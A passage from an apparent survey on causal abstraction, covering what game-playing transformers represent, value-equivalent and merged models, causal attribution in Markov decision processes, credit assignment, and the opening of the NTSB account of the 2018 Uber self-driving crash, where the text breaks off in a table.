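All five networks were worse at distinguishing boards that allowed the same moves than boards that allowed different moves, and each gap was statistically significant. Training on Othello games seems to encourage this. A transformer that learned only from the labelled examples scored 0.843 for distinguishing different boards, while one that had first learned to predict moves scored 0.624. The two scored almost the same for treating identical boards alike.

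This grouping is coarser than an ε-machine's. Two boards that allow the same moves now are in different causal states if they allow different moves later. In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the board. When the reconstruction was wrong, it often still allowed exactly the same moves as the true board.

However, the scores measure how well a network generalises from a few examples, not how much information it contains. With much more training data, the transformer that had learned to predict moves identified which colour had more discs on the board with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. It must therefore have contained much of the information about the board. An investigator might extract the board with a suitable decoder, but even a perfect picture of the board would not show the order of the moves. The list of moves gives that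 order and also determines every board in the game.

### A correct board and an illegal move

Even when a decoder finds the right state inside a network, the network may not have used it. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, studied this in 24 transformers trained on chess games. The transformers differed in training method and in whether their games were random or came from skilled play. Each one then played Black from 1,000 different openings against an adversary that used only legal moves, chosen to provoke an illegal reply.

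A network is sound if it always replies with a legal move, and none of the networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary tests. The strongest adversary picked the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It got an illegal reply in 97% to 99% of games against the networks trained on 10 million random games. A network trained on 16 million human games had a failure rate below 40%, but the rate rose to 86% when games started from positions reached by 60 random moves.

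The researchers used linear probes to see what the networks represented. These are simple decoders that estimate which piece stands on each square from a network's internal state. If a network makes an illegal move because it represents the board incorrectly, the move should usually be legal on the probe's version of the board. The researchers tested this with illegal moves provoked by an adversary that tried to make the probe as inaccurate as possible. In the networks trained on the three largest datasets, only 2% to 19% of these moves were legal on the probe's board. For networks trained on the smallest datasets, the share was as high as 58%.

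Two further results suggest the networks hardly used the information the probes found. Against the networks trained on 10 million random games, the adversary that attacked the probe caused fewer illegal moves than one that played at random. The researchers also compared the changes to the internal state that would most improve the probe's board with those that would most improve the next-move prediction. The two changes were nearly at right angles in all 24 networks, so a small change that improved either the board or the prediction would barely affect the other.

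Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles too, so the second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks were also small, with 86 million parameters, and all had the same architecture. Balogh and Jelasity acknowledge that earlier research on Othello found the board information did influence the network's moves. But their own results show that an investigator cannot assume this influence.

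Suppose investigators want to know why one of these networks played an illegal move. If they decode the board and find it correct, they still can't explain the move. A log of the game doesn't help either, because they already know the position. They would need to save the network's internal state, change parts of it and see which changes alter the move.

### Models trained only on reward, value and policy

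Some planning programs learn a model that doesn't have to predict observations. The best-known is DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games without access to their rules. It converts recent observations into an internal state. Its model predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state from the current internal state and a possible action. It also predicts the value and the policy from each internal state. Training improves the predictions of reward, value and policy, but does not require the internal state to resemble anything in the world.

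The idea behind such models is value equivalence. Choose a set of policies and a set of functions v that assign a value to each state. Two models are value equivalent if, for every state and every chosen policy and function, they agree on the expected value of

R + γ v(next state),

where R is the immediate reward and γ the discount factor. How much a model can discard depends on the chosen sets. If v is 1 for one particular state and 0 for all others, the models must agree on the probability of reaching that state. Requiring agreement for every such function and every policy would therefore preserve the whole transition table. A planner that needs correct values only for the policies it is likely to use can merge much more.

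For example, suppose the warehouse robot always scrapes the frame at a narrow door, for a reward of −0.3, and hits a worker at a blind corner with probability 0.3, for a reward of −1. The expected reward is −0.3 in both places. If the run then ends and the robot has no better action in either place, a value-equivalent model can merge them. Bisimulation would keep them apart as long as "collision" was a label. Merging the door with the corner hides whether anyone was in danger, which is a different loss from hiding how a collision came about, as happens when a skid is merged with a worker in the aisle.

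This training method can lead to this loss, but a network with spare capacity can still represent the two places differently. Investigators would have to examine the particular network, for instance by training a decoder to reconstruct the camera image from its internal state. As with the chess networks, a successful reconstruction would show that the information was present, but not that it affected the robot's choice.

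If the recorder had saved the camera images, investigators could tell from them whether the robot was at the door or the corner. But images exist only for places the robot reached. Before it acts, a planner like MuZero also generates many imagined internal states, and its choice depends on what it predicts for them. To find out why the robot chose the blind corner, investigators would also need a record of those states and a way to work out which real situations they represented.

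## Causal abstraction: when several values may be treated as one

Bisimulation and causal states merge situations that lead to the same predictions. Causal abstraction applies a stricter test, in which a detailed structural causal model and a simpler one must give matching results after an intervention.

### The matching requirement

In an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018), a campaign for a ballot proposition can run one, both or neither of two advertisements before 99 people vote. The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters and young single people, and the members of each group respond to the advertisements in the same way. The detailed model has a variable for each voter, while the simple model has only the number of votes in favour from each group and which side won.

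We can predict what an advertisement does to the group totals by running it in the detailed model and then adding up the votes, or by simplifying first and running it in the simple model. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same result.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2017. Let τ be the function that converts a detailed state into a simple one, and ω the function that converts an intervention on the detailed model into one on the simple model. The simple model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

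the distribution of τ(detailed state) after i = the distribution of the simple state after ω(i).

In the voting example, the only allowed interventions are on the advertisements, because changing only voter 3's vote has no clear counterpart in the simple model. Since all votes count equally, an investigator could still calculate a winning voter's degree of responsibility from the group totals, but couldn't tell from them whether voter 3 was on the winning side.

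Beckers and Halpern object that two models can satisfy this definition and still differ in important ways. The definition compares only distributions, so a convenient choice of probabilities can hide a difference in the mechanisms. For example, the two coin models of a medical treatment disagree about counterfactuals, but each is an exact transformation of the other if τ and ω leave everything unchanged. Beckers and Halpern also object that a modeller can choose ω separately from τ, which can hide differences between interventions.

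In their own definition, τ determines which interventions correspond, and the results must match for each value of the noise separately:

τ(L(u, i)) = H(τᵤ(u), ω(i)) for every noise value u and every allowed intervention i.

L(u, i) is the state that the detailed model reaches with noise u after intervention i, H is the same for the simple model, and τᵤ translates the noise. Models that match at every noise value under this translation also agree on counterfactuals. The coin models fail this requirement because a patient's survival never depends on the treatment in one model and always does in the other, so no translation of the noise can match them.

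Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version in practice. It forms each simple variable from a separate group of detailed variables.

### Which values can share a name

Forming a simple variable usually means treating several detailed values as one. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, give a condition for doing this safely. Let v and w be any two detailed states that τ converts into the same simple state. For a group C of detailed variables, let f_C be the equations that produce their values, and τ_C the part of τ that simplifies them. The abstract invariance condition is

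τ_C(f_C(v, u)) = τ_C(f_C(w, u)) for all such v and w, every group C and every noise value u.

Two values can be treated as one only if swapping one for the other never changes anything downstream that the simple model represents.

Their example is a simplified model of heart disease with two kinds of cholesterol. LDL raises the risk and HDL lowers it, and each is either high (1) or low (0).

| HDL | LDL | Total | LDL minus HDL | Risk of heart disease |
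|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |

Total cholesterol violates the condition, because a total of 1 covers one person with a risk of 0.9 and another with a risk of 0.1. No model that contains only the total can give both answers. According to Xia and Bareinboim, real studies of total cholesterol often have conflicting results for this reason. The difference between LDL and HDL does satisfy the condition. It merges only the first and last rows, and the same values of the noise produce the disease in both. (This works because the example is so simple. Real cholesterol levels vary continuously.)

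Replacing several quantities with their total can also be sound if each has the same effect. In an example that Beckers and Halpern take from Rubenstein and colleagues, several quantities X affect several quantities Y, and an extra unit of any X adds the same amount to the sum of the Ys. A simple model can then use the average X to predict the average Y.

The condition is stricter than bisimulation, which compares only probabilities. Suppose exactly one of two doors is locked, and each is equally likely to be the locked one. A robot has the same chance of getting through either door, so its positions in front of the two doors are bisimilar. But a robot that got stuck at one door would have got through the other, so the condition forbids merging the two positions.

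Xia and Bareinboim prove that a simple model can reproduce every counterfactual probability that has a counterpart in its variables if and only if the detailed model, or another with the same counterfactual probabilities, satisfies the condition. One can build the simple model by keeping the original noise and applying τ to the results of the original equations.

Even when a merge is sound, the simple model can be wrong. In another of their examples, a drug comes in two doses, and the simple model represents only whether a patient took both. This merge satisfies the condition. The drug helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both doses. About 85% of the patients who took both recovered, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A simple model fitted only to the records can match them exactly and still predict 85% in that case.

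### Merging two insurance plans

Modellers often merge values that have different effects, either because they don't know the effects differ or because they need a smaller model. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example with two insurance companies and three plans. Whether an insurer approves a claim depends only on the plan and chance.

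| | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of company 1's customers | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Share of company 2's customers | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance of approval | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Plans 1 and 2 cost less than plan 3, so an analyst merges them into "cheap". This violates the condition, because their approval rates are 0.9 and 0.1. The effect of a cheap plan now depends on how often each company sells each of the two. At company 1, a fraction 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 of cheap plans are plan 1. At company 2, the fraction is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. The chances of approval with a cheap plan are therefore

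company 1: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

company 2: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26.

Suppose company 2 refuses a claim under plan 2. In the detailed model, the claim would have had the same 0.1 chance of approval if company 1 had sold the plan, so the company affected the claim only through the plan it sold. In the merged model, switching from company 2 to company 1 while keeping the plan "cheap" raises the chance from 0.26 to 0.74, so the company seems to affect approval directly. A regulator might conclude that company 2 treats claims unfairly and investigate its claims department, when the problem is the plan. Company 2 may still deserve some blame for selling the bad plan more often, but not for how it handles claims.

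An analyst could avoid the apparent direct effect by using one approval rate for both companies. If each company has half of the customers, plans 1 and 2 are equally common overall, so the approval rate for a cheap plan is 0.5. But using a single rate omits a real difference between the companies' customers.

### Moving the lost detail into the noise

Xia and Bareinboim propose a repair called a projected abstraction, which divides the plan into a visible part, "cheap" or "expensive", and a hidden part, which cheap plan it is. The hidden part becomes background noise, where the two cheap plans have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at company 1 and 0.2 and 0.8 at company 2. Giving someone a cheap plan then means picking one of the two at random with their company's probabilities. Xia and Bareinboim prove that, if we interpret interventions this way, the model matches the detailed one on every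 counterfactual about the simple variables.

The repaired model needs an arrow from company to approval, because the company's identity is evidence about the hidden plan. An investigator who didn't know about the merge could easily misread the arrow as meaning that the companies handle claims differently. A merged variable can also create the appearance of a hidden common cause. If the plan also determined how fast the insurer pays, approval and fast payment would be correlated among customers with cheap plans.

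Xia and Bareinboim tested the added arrows on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The digit influenced the picture, and the picture determined a colour label. They reduced each picture to "light" or "dark" and trained neural networks to estimate how the shade affects the label for a given digit. A model with the added arrow became more accurate with more data and outperformed one that used the full pictures. A model without the arrow never learned the right answer, even with more data.

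Another experiment used generated pictures to answer counterfactual questions. Most 0s in the data were red and most 5s were cyan, but if the digit in a picture of a cyan 5 had been 0, the result should be a cyan 0. An earlier method produced reasonable pictures when it compressed each picture to 16 numbers but failed when it compressed each to one bit. The new method worked even with one bit because it samples the missing detail. If a picture contains 100 bits of information and the compressed version keeps 10, the method draws the other 90 at random from what is plausible given those 10.

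Sampling the 90 bits is useful for generating realistic pictures, but an investigator could mistake them for evidence of what a particular picture contained, when they show only what such a picture might contain. Likewise, the 0.26 chance of approval with a cheap plan is an average that applies to no individual customer of company 2, because the chance is 0.9 under plan 1 and 0.1 under plan 2.

Xia and Bareinboim considered using the plan that the customer would have had without the intervention. They decided against it, partly because analysts usually can't observe that plan once someone has intervened, and because it doesn't help if the customer would have had plan 3. Using it would also make the plan and the approval share noise, which would make effects harder to estimate from data. These are good reasons when estimating an average effect. But in a dispute over one refused claim, the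 customer's actual plan is the most important fact, and the insurer's files would normally contain it.

### Reasoning from effects back to causes

Investigators reason backwards from an outcome, and two models that agree on every intervention can still lead them to different conclusions. *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2022) gives an example with a detailed model of environmental stress, smoking and cancer, and a simple model of only smoking and cancer.

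| | Detailed model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer if everyone smoked | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Risk of cancer if nobody smoked | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Share of people who smoke | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Share of cancer patients who smoke | 0.63 | 0.95 |

They measure abstraction error as the largest distance between the results of the two routes, intervening then simplifying and simplifying then intervening. Here it is 0, because the models agree about what smoking does. But they disagree about how many people smoke, which affects any inference from cancer back to smoking. In the simple model, the share of cancer patients who smoke is

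(0.80 × 0.62)/(0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.12) = 0.95.

Zennaro and colleagues introduce a measure of information loss to capture this difference. They convert the simple model's distribution back into the detailed variables, dividing probability equally among values the simple model doesn't distinguish. The loss is the distance between the result and the true distribution. In this example, it is about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to about 0.83. The loss comes from the wrong smoking rate and the missing environment variable, not from merging values. Changing the simple model's smoking rate to 0.20, close to the true rate, reduces the loss to 0.24 and leaves the abstraction error at 0.

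Abstraction error alone is a weak standard. A model that merges everything into a single state also has an error of 0, because it predicts the same state after every intervention. Its information loss is 0.37, compared with 0.44 for the model with the wrong smoking rate, because not distinguishing smokers from non-smokers is closer to the truth than getting the rate badly wrong. Rubenstein's definition can exclude the wrong smoking rate if the allowed interventions include doing nothing, since the two models' distributions without intervention must then match too.

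Even a model with no abstraction error and no information loss can hide a cause. Suppose the warehouse robot only ever drives fast in aisle 1, so that "danger" merges just the skid and the worker. Each has probability 0.15, so dividing the 0.30 for "danger" equally between them recovers the true distribution exactly, and the information loss is 0. The abstraction error is also 0, because both dangers always end in a collision. But a log that records only "danger" doesn't show which one occurred. Zennaro and colleagues' measure doesn't reflect this ambiguity, because it compares distributions over many runs and blame concerns one run.

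### A sound merge that hides a cause

The case against relying on the abstract invariance condition for blame has three premises:

1. The condition compares only what follows from two values.
2. Whether an earlier event caused an outcome can depend on which value occurred in between.
3. Two values can have the same consequences but imply different answers about the earlier event.

If all three are true, a merge can satisfy the condition and still hide the cause.

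We can test this on the full warehouse example by describing a run with three variables: the action, the hazard ("skid", "worker 1", "worker 2" or "clear") and the outcome. The outcome is a collision unless the hazard is "clear". Merging the three dangerous values into "danger" satisfies the condition, because each of them leads to a collision whatever the noise. The condition also doesn't restrict how the action produces the hazard, since we can always compute the original hazard first and then replace any dangerous value with "danger". But speed was a but-for cause only after a skid, so the merge removes information needed to assign blame.

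Similarly, in the cholesterol model, LDL minus HDL is 0 for a patient with two high levels and for a patient with two low levels. Suppose both patients stay healthy. The patient with high levels would have developed heart disease if HDL had been low, so high HDL was a but-for cause of that patient's health. Changing the other patient's HDL would have made no difference, because low LDL kept that patient healthy. Merging the two cases is sound, but the merged value doesn't show whether HDL protected the patient.

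### What a sound abstraction preserves

A defender of causal abstraction can reply that a sound merge preserves every counterfactual that the merged model can express. The robot's merged model does this if we keep the original noise, but it cannot express a question about skids. Similarly, Xia and Bareinboim point out that a nutritional model that records only calories has no counterpart for a meal with 5 grams of carbohydrate, because 5 grams of protein also contain 20 calories. If investigators need to ask about skids or carbohydrate, they have chosen the wrong variables, and the theory of abstraction is not at fault.

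The reply is right that a sound merge doesn't make these answers false. It also shows that a builder can't use the condition to choose which variables to keep, because even a single-state model satisfies it. But the reply doesn't refute the argument, for two reasons.

A model that merges several values into one can include every variable a question mentions and still be unable to represent the evidence needed to answer it. For example, "Would this robot have collided if it had driven slowly?" mentions only speed and collision, and the merged model includes both. Footage of a skid would settle the question, but investigators who have it can enter the skid in the merged model only as "danger", so the answer stays at 0.5.

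The other reason is that some verdicts depend on more than the counterfactuals in the simple model. In the example of the two children who throw rocks at a bottle, dropping the variables for whose rock hit leaves a three-variable model. This model preserves every counterfactual about the throws and the bottle, because the bottle breaks in both models whenever at least one child throws. But it makes Billy's throw part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

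The but-for test is more robust because, for events that the simple model can describe, it depends only on counterfactuals that a sound abstraction preserves. Anyone who knew the exact noise would therefore get the same verdict from both models. Knowing the noise would not, however, correct the simple model's verdict about Billy.

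## Compressing a model while keeping the causes of a failure

Someone who merges a model's states while preserving its predictions can lose the cause of a failure without noticing. One remedy is to search for the cause in the merged model and undo part of the merge whenever the search fails. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) developed such a method in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* and tested it on simulated vehicles.

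### Causes that make a failure more likely

In the Halpern-Pearl definition, the equations settle everything once the background noise is fixed. Halpern's advice for random systems is to move all the randomness into the noise. Rafieioskouei and colleagues object that this limits what one can say about a system whose own actions are partly random, for instance because its measurements are imprecise. They use a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn, which compares probabilities instead. An event is a probabilistic actual cause of an outcome under two conditions:

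1. There is a possible run in which both occur.
2. In every alternative without the event, but with a chosen set W of other circumstances the same as in the actual run, the outcome has a strictly lower probability.

Their main example is a car in a valley that tries to reach a flag at position 0.6. It starts at position 0 and accelerates. Because of noise, it is equally likely to get to position 0.3 at a velocity of 0.01 (a slow start) or to position 0.4 at a velocity of 0.03 (a fast start). A slow start leads with probability 0.7 to a state from which the car fails 90% of the time, and otherwise to a state from which it fails 20% of the time. After a fast start, it fails 30% of the time. With nothing held fixed, the two probabilities are

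failure through a slow start: 0.5 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.345

failure without a slow start: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The first is larger, so the slow start is a cause of failure.

### Merge, search, split

On a large model, checking every candidate in this way is slow. The method therefore starts from a much smaller model and enlarges it only when necessary:

1. Choose some predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the position is at least 0.3", and merge all states that give the same answers.
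2. Keep the different transition probabilities of the merged states as options, and calculate the lowest and highest probability of failure that any choice of options allows.
3. Accept a candidate as a cause only if the lowest probability of failing through it is greater than the highest probability of failing without it.
4. If no candidate passes, split the merged state with the widest range of failure probabilities, or the one with the most options, and search again.

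Unlike partition refinement for bisimulation, this procedure can merge states that lead to different futures. In the car example, the predicates test whether the velocity is at least 0.03 and whether the position is at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.6. The predicates have the same values in the slow start and the two states that can follow it, so the procedure merges all three. But their probabilities of failure are 0.69, 0.9 and 0.2, and the method has to allow for the lowest.

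| Model | Candidate | Failure through it, at least | Failure without it, at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | slow start and the two states after it | 0.10 | 0.15 | not accepted |
| Merged | the other remaining candidate | 0.15 | 0.45 | not accepted |
| After one split | slow start | 0.345 | 0.15 | cause |

The merged state has the widest range, from 0.2 to 0.9, so the method splits it into its three original states. The slow start then gets the same score as in the original model.

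The article's formula and solver instructions are more lenient than this worked example. They count every run that reaches the candidate, as long as failure is still possible from there, whether or not the run fails. By that count, the merged state would score 0.5 against 0.15 and pass without a split. The example follows Fenton-Glynn's definition more closely.

### What a successful search proves

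Rafieioskouei and colleagues prove that any cause found in the merged model is also a cause in the original. The true probability of failing through the candidate is at least the lower bound, and the true probability of failing without it is at most the upper bound. So if the lower bound is greater than the upper bound, failing through the candidate is also more probable than failing without it in the original model.

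Finding no cause in the merged model does not show that there is none. When the bounds overlap, as they do for the car before the split, the true probabilities could be in either order. An investigator who stopped at the merged model could wrongly conclude that the slow start did not cause the failure.

The guarantee also covers only the question used in the search. Suppose the warehouse robot is equally likely to drive fast or slowly in aisle 1. The probability that it drives fast and collides is 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, and the probability that it drives slowly and collides is 0.075. With nothing held fixed, driving fast counts as a cause of collisions, and the model that merges the skid and the worker into "danger" can show this. But if the log records a worker, the speed made no difference, and the merged model cannot show that.

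To get this case right, the analyst has to include the worker's movement in W, but the merged model has no variable for the worker.

The method has versions that handle such cases. One restricts merging to preserve the pattern of every variable in W. Another divides the original model into parts within which those variables change in the same order, though the number of paths to sort can grow exponentially. Either would keep the worker distinct from the skid, but only if someone had already put the worker in W. The car example does not test this part of the method because its W is empty.

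The search also does not take a log as input. It finds states that can cause a given kind of failure, and an investigator then has to check whether the run in question passed through one. Even if it did, the method only compares probabilities. Some of the cars that started slowly and failed might also have failed after a fast start, and the method does not identify which ones.

### Three simulated vehicles

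The researchers tested the method on the mountain car, a lunar lander and the autopilot of an F-16 fighter jet, using models with between 84 and 47,915 states. They report that merging cut the search time by up to 95%. On the largest F-16 model, with 13,842 states, it fell from 9,582 seconds to 396. On some small models, merging took more time than it saved. One F-16 model with 101 states took 1.03 seconds to search directly and at least 1.35 seconds with merging.

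In one F-16 run, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet without exceeding its safety limits. The search identified the cause of failure as a state with an altitude of 1,293 feet, an airspeed of 610 and particular values for three other variables. Failure was certain from that state, but had a probability of only 0.19 from a similar state at 1,241 feet. The researchers explain that the aircraft had climbed so far that the autopilot made an abrupt correction, which pushed the G-force below its lower limit. Their explanation is more useful than the state itself, which is too specific, just as "scarlet" is too specific a cause when a pigeon pecks at anything red.

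The experiments measure speed and are weak evidence that the method finds the right causes. The original simulators were deterministic, so the researchers added noise and generated the transition probabilities at random. For a state with k possible successors, they drew k numbers between 0 and 1 and divided each by their sum, so a different draw could change which states count as causes.

The time saved also depends heavily on the initial predicates. If they are too coarse, the method needs many rounds of splitting, and if they are too fine, the merged model is hardly smaller than the original. Poorly chosen predicates can also merge failed states with successful ones, which makes it unclear whether the merged state counts as a failure. The researchers advise choosing predicates that separate them, so the user has to know something about the failure before the search begins.

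### Bounds and averages

A merged model can instead store the average of the original transition probabilities. This gives a single number for each transition and makes a verdict more likely, but the verdict can be wrong.

Suppose the car's slow start leads to the riskier of the two later states with probability 0.1 instead of 0.7. The probability of failing through a slow start is then 0.5 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.135, which is less than 0.15, so the slow start is no longer a cause. Averaging the rows of the three merged states gives a 1/3 chance of staying in the merged state, 11/30 of failing and 3/10 of succeeding. A car that enters the merged state eventually fails with probability (11/30)/(2/3) = 0.55, so the score is 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275. This is above 0.15, so the averaged model would wrongly classify the slow start as a cause. The bounds would still be 0.10 and 0.15, so the bounded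 method would return no verdict.

*Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar contrast for planning. In one of its examples, the best policy reaches a target with probability 0.6. Merging two states and averaging over them lowers this to 0.5. Adding a third state to the group raises it to 1, because the merged model lets the agent keep trying until it succeeds.

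Instead of averaging, a compressed model can keep bounds in two ways. An interval model records the lowest and highest probability of each transition. A game model lets an imaginary opponent choose which of the merged states the agent is really in. The true value always lies between the best and worst cases of either model. The game's bounds are usually narrower, because the interval model can combine extremes that come from different original states. In experiments comparing these methods with averaging, the interval bounds gave no information on about half of the benchmarks, because they ran from 0 to 1.

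Judging a group of states as a unit can mislead, even when the probabilities are exact. In *Foundations of Probability-Raising Causality in Markov Decision Processes*, Baier, Piribauer and Ziemek (2022) define a cause as a set of states that raises the probability of the effect, whatever policy the agent follows. The strict version of the definition requires every state in the set to raise the probability, while the global version requires this only of the set as a whole. They recommend the global version for monitoring systems in which some states are indistinguishable.

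The original car example shows the difference. The car fails with probability 0.345 + 0.15 = 0.495 overall, and with probability 0.69 once it has reached either of the two states after a slow start. Together these states are a global cause. But the car fails only 20% of the time from the safer state, which is below the overall rate. If the log did not distinguish the two states, an investigator using the global version would blame the safer one for failures it made less likely.

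### Grouping states by their reasons

Schmidt and colleagues also propose a way to choose which states to merge. They fix a property, such as avoiding an empty battery, and merge states that meet or violate it for the same reasons.

One example is an electric taxi on a 3 × 3 grid. Its state consists of its two grid coordinates, its battery level from 0 to 5, and whether it has a passenger, which gives 93 states. Each move uses charge and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the taxi gets stuck in traffic. A charging station in one corner refills the battery. A 100 × 100 grid would have about ten million states.

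The method first calculates the lowest achievable risk of an empty battery from every state, then selects a set of states, such as those with a low risk. Next, it looks for causes, defined as minimal combinations of predicates that guarantee a state is in that set. One cause is "battery at least 1, and both coordinates at least 2", which describes a taxi at the charging station with some charge left. States that satisfy the same causes form a group. The passenger appears in no cause, so states that differ only in the passenger can be merged.

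An iterative version repeats the process for successive slices of the state space and produces finer groups. The researchers compared both versions with the more common approach of dropping whole variables that have no causal relevance. That approach removed nothing in 38% of their benchmarks, because every variable was causally relevant somewhere in the state space.

The basic version kept less than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. The iterative version usually kept more states, but gave narrow bounds on 10 of the 14 and good policies on 5. Using causes calculated on a small model also shrank larger versions of it to less than 20% of their size, though the resulting policies were often worse and sometimes as bad as possible. The main practical obstacle is that the method has to solve the full model before compressing it. Some searches for causes also did not finish within 12 hours.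 Schmidt and colleagues describe the method as a step towards handling large models, not a complete solution.

The merged models were judged by their size, the width of the bounds and the quality of the policies. None of these measures shows whether an investigator could still explain a particular run. The causes also explain why a state is safe or dangerous from that point on, not how the system reached it. A taxi with one unit of charge might have used the rest in traffic or on a needless detour, and the method treats the two cases alike because the original model already does.

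For the warehouse robot, with "reaches a collision" as the property, a single condition identifies every state from which a collision is certain, namely that the state is not "start", "clear" or "bay". The skid and the workers all satisfy this condition, so the smallest set of causes would group them together. To separate them, an investigator would need a property that differs between them, such as "a slow robot would have been safe".

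### When a less detailed outcome is better

The merging discussed so far removes information that an investigator might want, but too much detail in describing an outcome can create false causes. Evidence for this comes from credit assignment, the problem of working out which of a learning agent's earlier actions should be reinforced for a later reward.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) proposed asking how relevant an action was to reaching a later state. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found that this goes wrong when states are detailed. They measure the contribution of action a, taken in state s, to an outcome u as

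w(s, a, u) = N(u | s, a)/N(u | s) − 1,

where N is the expected number of times u occurs later, with or without knowing that the agent chose a. A contribution of 0 means that the action made no difference.

In the main test, an agent on a track can pick up a key, then collects apples of varying value, and can finally open a door to a treasure if it has the key. Suppose it picks up the key half of the time. Apples are equally common with or without the key, so if u is "an apple of this value", the key's contribution is 0. But the agent's state includes whether it has the key. If u is "an apple of this value while holding the key", picking up the key doubles the expected number of occurrences, and its contribution is 1. The agent then gives the key credit for every apple, and this noise obscures the credit the key deserves for the treasure.

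In the extreme case, every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so every action was necessary to reach that state and appears to have contributed. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the state-based method is then no better than REINFORCE, a basic method that reinforces all earlier actions according to the total reward that followed. They also prove, for a simplified case with one decision and a reward only at the end, that describing outcomes in less detail never makes the learning signal noisier, as long as the descriptions still predict the reward.

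With 100 steps between the key and the door, and exact values for the contributions, the method that used only the size of the reward learned the task almost immediately, while the state-based method did barely better than REINFORCE. But reward size could also be too coarse a description. When the researchers gave the treasure the same value as one of the apples, the reward-based method could no longer distinguish them and did worse. A version that learned features of the rewarding objects still performed well.

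The same problem arises in assigning blame. If the robot's log records a worker, a slow robot would have hit the same worker a little later. Speed is therefore a but-for cause of "a collision at 10:42:07" but not of "a collision". The same is true of anything else that only affected the timing, such as a longer stop at the charger that morning. Merging all collisions into one outcome removes these false causes, whereas merging the skid with the worker removes detail about how the outcome came about. An investigator may therefore want a coarse description of the harm and a detailed description of how it came about. The description of the harm should still be fine enough to distinguish a bruise from a broken leg if a slow robot would only have bruised the worker.

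### Separating skill from luck

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that their method, counterfactual contribution analysis, answers intervention questions despite its name. It doesn't infer the outside influences in a run and hold them fixed. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) try to do both in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*.

They illustrate the need for it with a task in which the first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets a reward. On the luck branch, a coin toss determines the reward, so the last action deserves no credit. None of the earlier methods they examined, including the one from 2023, assigned credit correctly throughout.

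The paper's method replaces some of the actions in a recorded run with those of a baseline policy and simulates the result. The simulation reuses the logged result wherever its state and action match the log, and draws a new one elsewhere. The Shapley value then divides the difference in reward among the actions. In a 100-step version of the task without added noise, several earlier methods did as well or better, but with noisy rewards the new method learned more reliably than all of them.

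Drawing a new result assumes that different actions have independent noise. Li and colleagues point out that any Markov decision process can be represented this way without changing its best policy, so the assumption is harmless for training, but it can be badly wrong for blame. If the robot drove fast and met a worker, the method would estimate the ordinary 0.15 chance of a collision for a slow robot, even though a slow robot would certainly have hit the same worker. If the fast robot skidded, the method would again estimate 0.15, but the correct probability is 0.

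The credit also depends on the baseline. In a small grid world, an agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. If the baseline is a policy that acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, but if it is one that heads straight for the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost none, because that policy would have taken them anyway. An inquiry makes the same choice when it compares a driver with either a careful driver or an average one.

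Other researchers apply counterfactual credit assignment to agents built on language models. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes some methods that replace one turn of a conversation with a default and ask a language model to estimate how the rest would have gone. Changing the default or the model changes the quantity being estimated. The survey also warns that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from a causal contribution.

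## Tracing the causes of driving crashes, on the road and in simulation

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo to which Uber had added experimental driving software. An operator employed by Uber sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software then failed to predict where she was going.

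### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history. The usual goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was to drive along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

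| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
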